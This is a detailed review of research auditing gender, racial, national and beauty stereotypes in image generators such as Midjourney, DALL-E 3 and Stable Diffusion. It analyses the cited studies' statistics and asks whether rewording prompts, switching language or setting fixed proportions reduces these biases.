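The most careful recent audit of Midjourney tested only one version. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated 1,344 pictures with Midjourney V6.1, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. They made half in early March 2025 and the rest four weeks later, so that a brief fluctuation in one product would not determine the results.

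Midjourney released V7 during the second round, but the researchers kept using V6.1, so the two rounds don't compare versions. Their results describe the images V6.1 produced in the spring of 2025, and can't show whether it was more or less stereotyped than V5 or V6.

All the prompts began with "color portrait photograph of a". In the test of who appears, they ended with "person", "warm person" or "competent person", because people stereotypically associate warmth with women and competence with men. Each product generated 64 pictures per prompt. One researcher labeled all the people in the pictures by hand. A second independently labeled a fifth of them and agreed every time.

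| Women's share | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Midjourney V6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |

The word "warm" made little difference, but "competent" raised the share of men across all three products from 26.6% to 76.6%. Weinmann and colleagues describe a man as 9.03 times more likely with "competent". However, 9.03 is the ratio of the odds (the number of men divided by the number of women). The probability of getting a man rose by a factor of about 2.9.

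They also conclude that Midjourney did not over-represent men among competent people, since its 57.8% share of men could be a chance departure from an even split. This is right by the parity standard, but the word "competent" still halved women's share, which is itself a stereotype. The 42-point drop was about twice DALL-E 3's. Midjourney came closer to parity for "competent person" only because it had started with so many women.

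Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the large share of women for "person" might come from companies' efforts to reduce bias, including OpenAI's. This explanation fits their data poorly, because OpenAI's product was the one that showed a balance of women and men. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since "color portrait photograph" could steer a model toward women if its training pictures include many such portraits of women. Either way, the result is evidence against a general rule that models default to men. The Midjourney audits that found mostly men used prompts for workers rather than for a "person".

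### Smiles, tilted heads and the size of the face

The prompts for the other 768 pictures named a man or a woman, and the researchers measured three features of how each product presented them: smiling, head tilt and the prominence of the face. Psychologists have linked all three to status. Smiling or tilting the head to one side can make a person look less dominant. Pictures in the media tend to show more of a man's face and more of a woman's body, a pattern called face-ism, and viewers may judge a person with a more prominent face to be more competent.

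| Feature | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney V6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who smile | 100% | 0.8% | 97.3% |
| Women's smiles stronger than men's | Yes | Too few smiles to test | Yes |
| Women's heads more tilted | Yes, the largest gap | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| Men's faces fill more of the picture | Yes | Yes | No difference |

Across all three products, women's heads tilted by an average of 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6. Men's faces filled about 13% of the picture and women's about 10%. The researchers measured the strength of a smile by the curve of the lips, which averaged 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men in the two products whose people smiled. They didn't show the pictures to viewers, so the study doesn't establish whether differences of this size affect anyone's judgement.

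DALL-E 3 had all three biases, even though it showed almost as many women as men for "person". A product can therefore show men and women equally often and still present women in more submissive poses. Audits of DALL-E 2 had also found that women smiled more than men, which suggests that this difference persisted in DALL-E 3, though those audits used pictures of people at work.

The change in Midjourney's smiles is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had found that women smiled more than men in its pictures, but in V6.1 only two of about 256 people smiled. Midjourney's style may have changed, or the prompt "color portrait photograph" may produce more serious faces than "a portrait of" a worker. If the style changed, the gap between men and women closed because the smiles disappeared, rather than because the model became less stereotyped.

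According to Weinmann and colleagues, Midjourney also produced the most varied people of the three and was the only one to include some who did not fit current standards of beauty. They did not measure this, but offer it as an observation for others to test.

### The missing comparison of Midjourney versions

The share of women in Midjourney's pictures of workers has not clearly risen over time. It was 23% in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, published in October 2026, women appeared in 24.6% of 134 pictures. Among the 67 pictures whose prompts named the job, the closest match to Zhou and colleagues' pictures, women appeared in 11, or 16%.

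These 11 jobs, which include nurse, dental hygienist, hairdresser and flight attendant, follow the usual pattern. Official US figures exist for eight of them, and women hold most of the jobs in seven of those. The exception is newscaster, for which the closest official category is 41% female.

The fall from 23% to 16% may not reflect a real change in Midjourney. With one picture per job, the true share in the newer set could be from about 9% to 27%, a range that includes the earlier figure. The two studies also used different lists of jobs, and one used a face-analysis program that tends to miss women. Neither paper states which version of Midjourney it tested, so the results can't show the effect of any particular release.

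An older audit, *A Friendly Face*, used V3, and Weinmann and colleagues used V6.1. None of these four studies tested two versions of Midjourney with the same prompts, and none reports demographic results that a reader can tie to V5, V7 or any V8 release. Evidence on race is even more limited. The main figure, that 9% of the workers shown were Black, comes from Zhou and colleagues and has no version number.

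A direct comparison of at least some Midjourney versions would not be hard to run. For another part of its dataset, pictures that imitate security cameras, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* selected V6, V6.1 or V7 by adding the version to the prompt. An auditor could request 100 pictures of judges from each version the same way. V8.1 would need more care because of its personalization profiles.

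## What do the models draw when the prompt names a nationality or ethnic group?

A prompt such as "an African man and his house" fixes who should appear, so it can reveal only presentational bias, which is stereotyping in the details the prompt leaves open. These include the man's clothes, his house, the objects around him and the look of his face. A developer can't remove this bias by balancing how often each group appears, because a model that gives every African man a shack would still do so if it drew African men more often.

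These tests also need a different standard of comparison. Pictures of engineers can be checked against official figures for women's share of the profession, but no such figures exist for how an African man's house should look. Researchers have instead compared pictures of different nationalities with one another, checked pictures against lists of known stereotypes, or asked for the opposite of a stereotype to see whether the model could draw it.

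### An African man and his fancy house

Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for images of an American man, an Ethiopian man and an Iraqi man with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the other two were broken or in bad condition. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce a scene of war.

The researchers also used counter-stereotype prompts, which ask for the opposite of the stereotype. They asked for an African man with "his fancy house" and then with "his mansion", and the model still drew simple huts or broken buildings. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. Ethiopians are on average poorer than Americans, but that can't explain these pictures, because the prompts had ruled out an average house. A Google Image Search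 for an African man and his mansion found a man in opulent African-style clothes in front of an ornate house, so suitable photographs weren't completely missing online either.

DALL-E 2 had a similar fault, even after OpenAI introduced its fix to diversify the people drawn for under-specified prompts. It drew simpler, more worn houses beside an African man than beside an American man. When the prompt put both men next to one house, the house was in good condition.

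Wu and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 50 pictures per prompt. They first asked for an African man alone, then with his car, his house and his kitchen. All three versions' pictures showed poverty for all four prompts. When they asked for a "fancy house", versions 1.5 and 2.1 still drew poverty, but XL drew well-dressed men outside sophisticated houses with local features. XL also succeeded when the prompt said Congolese or Zimbabwean instead of African, but failed when it said Ethiopian.

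XL therefore improved only on some prompts that explicitly asked for wealth. Wu and colleagues credit its stronger text encoder and larger network, but its training pictures had also changed, so the cause is uncertain. Stable Cascade, a later Stability AI model, did not show the same improvement and drew poverty even for the "fancy house" prompt.

This evidence is qualitative. The researchers looked for signs such as malnutrition, poor housing and worn clothes, and published random examples, but didn't count how many of the 50 pictures showed these signs. Readers therefore can't tell whether XL succeeded nearly every time or only more often than before, or how different the Ethiopian pictures were from the Congolese ones.

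The example for Midjourney is even more limited. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) shows a single picture that V5.1 generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", in which the doctor supervising the children is an elephant.

### Known stereotypes of 135 nationalities

The largest test of national stereotypes covers many more countries but only one version, Stable Diffusion 1.4. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) started from an existing dataset of stereotypes about nationalities. Three annotators judged which of the dataset's 1,994 attributes a picture could show. The researchers kept the 385 that all three said could be pictured, such as "sombrero" and "poor", and dropped attributes such as "kind".

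The model then drew 15 pictures of a person from each of 135 national groups. Other annotators saw each picture without the name of the nationality. They chose the attributes they could see from a list that mixed stereotypes of that group with an equal number of random attributes. For each nationality, the researchers calculated:

stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of a stereotypical attribute ÷ average likelihood of a random attribute

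On average, stereotypical attributes were about three times as likely to appear as random ones, and in pictures of Nigerians they were 27 times as likely. Annotators saw "poor" in about half of the pictures of Bangladeshis. The ratio can be misleading for individual countries. It was infinite for Swedes and Togolese because the annotators never chose a random attribute for them, so an infinite ratio doesn't mean that their pictures were the most stereotyped.

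The list also mixes judgements such as "poor" with descriptions such as "dark skin", which would fit many accurate portraits of Sudanese people. Some of the threefold difference therefore comes from ordinary variation in how people look.

A second experiment is less open to this objection. Jha and colleagues requested pictures of each nationality with no attribute, with a stereotypical attribute and with a non-stereotypical one, then used CLIP to measure how similar the three sets were. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the pictures with no attribute were closer to the stereotypical set. If the stereotypes had made no difference, this would have been true of about half.

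They call this tendency a "stereotypical pull", and it was stronger for groups from the global South. "A Bangladeshi person", "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person" all produced similar pictures, whereas the pictures for "a Swiss person" looked quite different from those for both a rich and a poor Swiss person. Adding "fancy" had similarly changed little for African homeowners.

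### Stereotypes added before the picture exists

In newer products, a stereotype can enter the prompt before the image model runs. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the software that rewrites users' prompts in DALL-E 3, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and combined them with 31 pairs of a language and a place, such as Italian and Italy. They compared the resulting rewrites with those of English prompts that named no place.

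All three systems added a small set of national clichés. Egypt got pyramids and sphinxes, Mexico got sombreros and cactuses, and Saudi Arabia got deserts and palms. Finland got snow and pine trees even when the prompt was about advertising, politics or family life. The American prompts differed least from the versions that named no country. The researchers collected the DALL-E 3 prompts in January 2025 and the GPT Image 1.5 prompts in April 2026, so OpenAI's newer product still added these clichés.

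The rewriting was most repetitive for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Between 77% and 96% of the prompts for these places contained at least one of the ten most typical added words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". Rich countries are therefore also narrowly stereotyped, although more flatteringly than poor ones.

To test whether the rewriting affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two models that do not rewrite prompts themselves, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion XL and Flux 2. The prompts were about the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts, as were cobblestones and pubs of the British ones. For India, the models drew bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

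The experiment shows that prompt rewriting can cause such stereotypes, but the researchers ran the full version only for these four English-speaking settings. A smaller test on Switzerland also found an effect. OpenAI had used rewriting in DALL-E 3 to make the people in pictures more diverse, so the same process could vary who appeared while making their surroundings more stereotyped.

An outsider may also miss errors that are obvious to the people depicted. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), eight groups evaluated pictures of their own countries and repeatedly complained about unrealistic clothing. One Swiss German participant gave low scores to pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss. A participant from Kazakhstan said AI often blended in features from other Central Asian countries. The annotators for the 135-nationality study all lived in the United States, so they may have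 overlooked such mistakes.

The groups also disagreed about harm. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotyped pictures could hurt their country's tourism, while Swiss evaluators thought the opposite.

### Cars, laptops and teddy bears

Naming a group in the prompt can change a picture even if the picture contains no people. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*When Cars Have Stereotypes*, 2025) had five models generate pictures of eight products, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. Some prompts named only the product, while others added an age group, a gender or an ethnic group, as in "car for women". Each prompt produced 20 pictures, 8,000 in total.

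GPT Image 1 drew chocolate-brown teddy bears for Black people in all 20 pictures. It also put Japanese script on laptops for Asian people and the words "Latinx Time" on clocks. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, drew only white cars for white people. Prompts that named women had a similar effect. Flux 2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold, and Google's newer Nano Banana 2 also drew rose-gold laptops for women in a follow-up test.

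Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to label eight features of each product and its background, such as colour and body type. They compared the features of pictures from the plain prompt with those of pictures from prompts naming each group. Their score is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of features and 1 if they have nothing in common. A low score means the plain prompt already produces pictures similar to that group's.

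| Product "for" | GPT Image 1 | Stable Diffusion XL | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Asian people | 0.302 | 0.217 | 0.269 |
| Black people | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.284 |
| Latinx people | 0.317 | 0.250 | 0.291 |

White people had the lowest score of the four ethnic groups in four of the five models, and Asian people had the lowest in Qwen-Image. XL's scores are too close together to say much with 20 pictures per prompt. In 56.4% of its pictures, XL also did not follow the instructions to show a single product and no people, which made its output look more varied than it was.

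The paper wrongly describes its most striking figure, reporting that all 20 pictures were identical in some feature for 26.6% of combinations of model, product and group. That percentage corresponds to 852 cases, but there were only 360 such combinations. The figures fit if the researchers counted each of the eight features separately for all 400 sets of pictures, including those from plain prompts, which gives 3,200 cases. Some of those features, such as whether the background contains text, could easily be the same in every product photo without any stereotype.

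A user who asks for a laptop "for Asian people" presumably wants the phrase to affect the image, so some difference is reasonable. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that a model gave the same answer 20 times when many others would have fitted the prompt.

In a follow-up with cars and sofas, adding the phrase "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups in GPT Image 1's images by 32.8%. But it also led the model to replace the stereotyped cars for men and women with nearly the same standard design.

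### How attractive the faces look

The broadest comparison of versions, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026), examined faces from 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each main prompt combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with a sex and one of eight jobs, and did not mention looks. These prompts, together with others that left out the label, the sex or the job, produced 51,300 faces.

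The main attractiveness scores came from two programs. SCUT was trained on ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces, and MEBeauty was trained on ratings of a multi-ethnic set of photographs. Both programs gave faces from "White" prompts higher average scores than faces from "Black" and "Nigerian" prompts in all 27 generators. The White–Nigerian gap passed a strict statistical test in all 54 comparisons, and the White–Black gap passed it in 46.

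These are the gaps for the three families, in points on each program's own scale. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Version | White–Black, SCUT | White–Black, MEBeauty | White–Nigerian, SCUT | White–Nigerian, MEBeauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
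| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Midjourney V6 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Midjourney V7 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Midjourney V8 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Stable Diffusion's gaps were all wider in XL than in version 1.5. They mostly narrowed afterwards, but 3.5 Large still had wider gaps than 1.5 in every column. OpenAI's White–Nigerian gap grew by about a third or more between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. Midjourney's gaps were slightly smaller in V8 than in V6, but there were roughly a hundred pictures per group from each version, so differences that small could be due to chance.

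National labels also had their own effects. In all the generators, "Nigerian" faces scored below "Black" ones, "Mexican" below "Hispanic/Latino" and "Indian" below "South Asian".

The scoring programs might give white faces higher scores in general, so Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. The White–Black gap in the photographs was 0.23 on SCUT and 0.38 on MEBeauty, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated faces. They then compared the generated faces with photographs of the same racial group, which cancels any fixed advantage for one group. White faces still gained more than Black faces. The programs could still be biased if the same improvement raises the score of a white face more than that of a Black face.

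Skin tone alone doesn't explain the result either. After the researchers adjusted for skin lightness, apparent age and about 40 other features, 77% of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty.

Nearly all the generators also made people more attractive than those in the photographs, possibly because developers select and tune for pictures that users like. Human and automated ratings differ on whether this tendency is weakening. In the table, the automated figures are averages of three measures, in standard deviations, and the human figures are points on a scale from 1 to 7.

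| Version | Lead over photographs, programs | Lead over photographs, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney V6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney V7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney V8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

Midjourney's faces moved closer to ordinary photographs when measured by the programs, but further away when judged by human raters. Nearly all of the change in the human ratings came between V6 and V7. The raters saw only 20 to 59 pictures per version, but chance would not easily explain a shift that large.

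Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on real photographs may not capture what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces, though they didn't test this. They use the human ratings to support claims about how people judge the faces' attractiveness. The racial gaps for individual versions are less certain because they are based only on the programs.

The researchers also ran a hiring experiment with 570 American adults. Each participant rated a set of job applicants whose profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Each set also included the same 12 applicants with real photographs. Participants who had seen the AI faces recommended 72.5% of those 12 for an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the 12 slightly less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such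 effect.

The experiment didn't test whether the racial gap affects hiring. It also used AI faces that the researchers picked for their looks. Those faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 in the human ratings, while the highest-rated generator averaged 5.16, so ordinary output may have a weaker effect.

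## Can users remove a stereotype by rewording the prompt?

Users can usually change who appears in a picture by describing the person they want, as in "a female surgeon", though this fails more often when the request contradicts a strong stereotype. Rephrasing the prompt, writing it in another language, or adding a general statement about fairness, such as "people of all genders can be surgeons", has unpredictable effects. None of these changes reliably produces a chosen mix of people across many pictures, so users who want one have to send different prompts for different pictures or ask for several people in one picture.

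### Naming the person

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested five multilingual image models with a set of prompts called MAGBIG. Five of MAGBIG's nine languages have masculine and feminine job titles, so the researchers could ask for a woman with a single word, such as the German "Studentin" (a female student). The models drew almost only women for these prompts. So they can draw a female firefighter, but they draw a man by default when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

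In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many more failures in a harder test. They used 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene. The first prompt left a trait open ("a mover helping with relocation"), the second asked for the stereotype ("a man mover") and the third asked for its opposite ("a woman mover"). They generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, and a second model judged which trait each picture showed.

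| Pictures from the open prompt that showed the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two | 80.9% | About 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | About 54% |

In the scenes with the strongest stereotypes, 31% of the pictures showed the stereotype even though the prompt asked for the opposite. For Stable Diffusion 3, the share was 48% in the scenes where its own default was strongest. Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture that the researchers sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

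These figures probably overstate how often ordinary requests fail. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. Some of the traits, such as "intimidating" or "kind and compassionate", are also hard to draw, whereas Friedrich and colleagues asked for close-ups of faces, which make gender easy to see. Dai and colleagues found equally strong defaults in OpenAI's GPT Image 2, but they didn't test whether it follows requests for the opposite.

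Naming a trait in the prompt also helps only users who have noticed that it is missing. It may leave other stereotypes in place. When prompted for a wealthy African man, Stable Diffusion put him in a suit but still gave him a simple house.

### Asking for fairness in general

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, were among the first to test whether a sentence about fairness changes the pictures. They added such sentences to prompts for minDALL-E, DALL-E-mini and Stable Diffusion, and added unrelated moral sentences as a comparison. Their 246 prompts make up a test set called ENTIGEN. For each set of jobs, they calculated:

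score = Σ ∣men − women∣ ÷ Σ (men + women)

The score is 0 if every job has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every job has only one gender. CLIP supplied the gender labels for these results:

| Added to "a photo of a [job]" | minDALL-E | DALL-E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [job] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
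| "if all genders can be a [job]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The sentence with "irrespective of their gender" improved the balance in all three models. But two sentences with nearly the same meaning had very different effects on minDALL-E, and the sentence about compassion helped DALL-E-mini more than either sentence about gender. Based on labels from human raters, which covered only the police officers and doctors, Stable Diffusion's score also fell further with the sentence about honesty (from 0.82 to 0.53) than with "irrespective of their gender" (to 0.68). Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the prompt at all, regardless of what the added words mean.

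When the researchers added the fairness sentence about gender, Stable Diffusion's average number of good pictures per occupation fell from 8.5 to 3. The model often drew several people at once, and the raters could not assign one gender to such a picture. Bansal and colleagues said they were not recommending the fairness sentences as a practical way to reduce bias.

Newer models respond more strongly, but not more reliably. For a pilot study of about 500 pictures, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five models for chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. They used a plain prompt and then one that added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Each prompt produced ten pictures per model, and people labeled them. These are averages over the five jobs, calculated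 from the published shares:

| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance from 50% by job, plain prompt | Distance from 50% by job, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |
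| All five | 52% | 75% | 37 | 37 |

The instruction added many women, but the gender split in the average job stayed as uneven as before. Grok-2 drew only men as chief executives and software engineers with the plain prompt, and only women with the instruction. Race shifted similarly. Among the people labeled Asian, Black or white, all of XL Turbo's nurses and teachers were white with the plain prompt. With the instruction, all the nurses were Black and all the teachers were Asian.

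Ten pictures are too few to measure any one job precisely. With samples that small, even a balanced model's results would differ from 50% by about 12 points on average, but every average in the table is well above 12.

A more specific request may work better. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite their open prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average stereotype score fell from 3.39 to 3.01 when the language model had to guess the stereotype, and to 2.60 when the researchers told it which one to avoid. When told, it might add only "regardless of gender". Both kinds of rewriting also reduced the share of pictures that matched the original prompt, from 87.5% to 76.4% when the model had to guess and to 80.4% when it was told.

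### Rephrasing the prompt

Small wording changes unrelated to fairness can alter who appears. Gupta and Brown used five neutral phrasings, such as "a photo of a judge" and "a headshot of a judge". The standard deviation of men's share of the pictures across these phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium.

Chance accounts for part of each figure, because there were only 20 pictures per phrasing. Even if the phrasing made no difference, the standard deviation would be about 11 points for a job whose pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, and about 5 points for one whose pictures showed 95% men. This may be one reason why the variation was larger for jobs that women usually hold, since the pictures of those jobs were more evenly split. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise between versions, because the gender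 splits by job were almost equally far from 50% in versions 1.5 and 3 Medium, so chance should have affected both about equally.

Users can describe the work instead of naming the job. MAGBIG includes prompts such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" in place of "an accountant". These descriptions made the pictures more balanced by gender on average, but still far more lopsided than if a coin flip had decided each person's gender. *BAFIS*, which reused MAGBIG's English and German prompts, found the same pattern in Midjourney V6.1, DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and two other models. But *BAFIS* combined the descriptions with prompts for groups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding the job title.

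With the descriptions, the models also more often showed someone at work against a detailed background, although the prompt asked for a face. One of them, MultiFusion, typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, compared with 109 when the prompt used the job title.

A prompt detail that seems unrelated to race can also change a person's skin colour. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked three commercial generators for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as coming from either a high-income or a low-income family. The table shows the resulting skin tones on the ten-step Monk scale, where higher numbers are darker and steps 1 to 5 count as light.

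| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average step, high income | Average step, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok-2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.26 | 5.06 |

Each occupation appeared with both incomes, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap. The researchers also tried stricter prompts that required a neutral expression, a plain background and no make-up. The gap narrowed slightly in all three generators, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

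A language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the skin tones. On photographs of real people, its labels were off by an average of 0.93 steps. Random errors of that size would not create a consistent gap between incomes, but the labels could be biased if clothing or lighting influenced them. The gap of 1.61 steps in GPT-5 Image-mini is probably too large for such bias to explain fully. A user who mentions a character's family background may therefore also get a different skin colour.

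### Changing the language

MAGBIG's prompts cover 150 occupations and 20 personal descriptions, and the five models produced more than 1.8 million pictures. All the models showed gender bias in all nine languages, but the amount varied. For example, MultiFusion's pictures were much more lopsided with Spanish prompts than with French ones. Grammar does not clearly explain the differences. English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese job titles mostly have no grammatical gender, yet prompts in those languages also produced stereotyped pictures.

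Translating a prompt can still change its meaning. German speakers use "Doktor" both for a male doctor and for a doctor of unspecified gender. With the same seed, MultiFusion generated nearly identical pictures for "doctor" and "Doktor", but the person's apparent gender differed.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the German gender star, which joins the masculine "Jurist" and the feminine "Juristin" (lawyer) into "Jurist\*in". The text encoder split this word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending. It split "Juristin" into the same stem and ending, so the model received similar input for the supposedly neutral word and the feminine one. The star sometimes changed the person in an image from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. It slightly improved the overall gender balance, but it could make the stereotype worse for a job the model already linked to women.

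In *BAFIS*, the choice between English and German had a large effect on race in some models. These are the shares of faces that the FairFace classifier labeled white:

| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Midjourney V6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

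Stable Diffusion 3 Medium may associate German words with pictures of people in Germany, though *BAFIS* didn't test this. DALL-E 3's share hardly changed, probably because its software translates German prompts into English before generating an image.

The finding that German prompts reduced gender bias in most job categories is doubtful. In construction and maintenance, for example, women made up 14% of the people generated from English prompts and 30% of those generated from German ones. But some German prompts explicitly asked for women, and these averages appear to include them. When the researchers left those prompts out and measured the average deviation from equal shares, they found no significant difference between the languages. With ordinary German job titles, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground generated more than 80% men.

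A low bias score can also mean that a model did not follow the prompt. In languages that the models tested on MAGBIG had not learned, both the pictures and their gender balance were close to random. Some models needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces.

### Why one prompt can't set a proportion

A prompt controls one picture at a time, not the proportion of women across many pictures. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of drawing a woman each time it is asked for "a CEO". Because it starts each picture from new random noise, the chance that ten separate requests all produce men is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

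The user then adds "half of CEOs should be women" and sends the new prompt ten times. The model draws each picture separately, so when it draws the seventh CEO, it has no information about the first six and can't correct an imbalance. A picture of a man fits the sentence as well as a picture of a woman, since both would belong in a balanced set. The sentence therefore provides no basis for changing any particular picture from what the model would most likely have drawn.

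The added words can still change the 5% chance, but the user doesn't control how. In training, a diffusion model learns to match each picture to its caption, and nothing penalises it for producing a lopsided set of pictures. The word "women" may therefore act as a description of each individual picture. If its effect is strong, nearly all the CEOs become women, and if it is weak, nearly all remain men. Grok-2's switch from only male to only female CEOs fits this account. The instruction in that study asked for diversity "across the batch", but the published code requested one picture at a time.

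A model could still produce balanced results if it learned to respond to "of any gender" by generating a man or a woman with equal probability, based on the random noise. Even then, only about a quarter of sets of ten images would contain exactly five men and five women.

Language models have a similar problem, even when they can state the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. This is only an analogy for image models, since random noise gives each picture a different starting point. It applies more directly to products in which a language model writes the image prompt.

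### Asking for a group or using a list

The argument does not apply when one picture contains several people. A single picture can show "four CEOs, two of them women", and a picture of four men would plainly not match that prompt. Even without such an instruction, groups were more balanced than single portraits in OpenAI's 2025 test of 4o image generation. Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage for language models that produce many answers at once. The average total variation distance from the requested proportions fell from 0.52 with separate answers to 0.03 when the model wrote a list in one call.

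A user who needs separate portraits can set the proportion by writing a prompt for each one. Five prompts for "a male CEO" and five for "a female CEO" will produce an even split if the model follows them all. Each prompt names one gender, so the result doesn't depend on how the model handles the word "half".

Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, built a tool that automates this. The user sets the share of each label with sliders. For each picture, the tool draws a label at random using those shares and adds it to the prompt. In their example, a user asks for ten pictures of a kind doctor and finds that more than 80% show people the tool labels Caucasian. The user then presses a button that gives every ethnicity on the list an equal chance.

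Random draws work well for large sets but can leave small ones uneven. With equal chances for men and women, about 11% of sets of ten would contain at least eight people of one gender. Fixing the number of people in each group avoids this. Nizam and Davis used this method to aim for equal shares of light, medium and dark skin in pictures of 30 occupations. They compared the results with ENTIGEN's approach and with *Fair Diffusion* (2023), a method that leaves the user's prompt unchanged and applies fairness instructions from a lookup table during image generation. The results table gives the deviation from equal shares for a variant of Stable Diffusion, where 0 is perfect balance and 0.667 means that everyone has the same skin type.

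| Method | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.179 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| ENTIGEN | 0.305 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| *Fair Diffusion* | 0.077 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Fixed numbers of separate prompts | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

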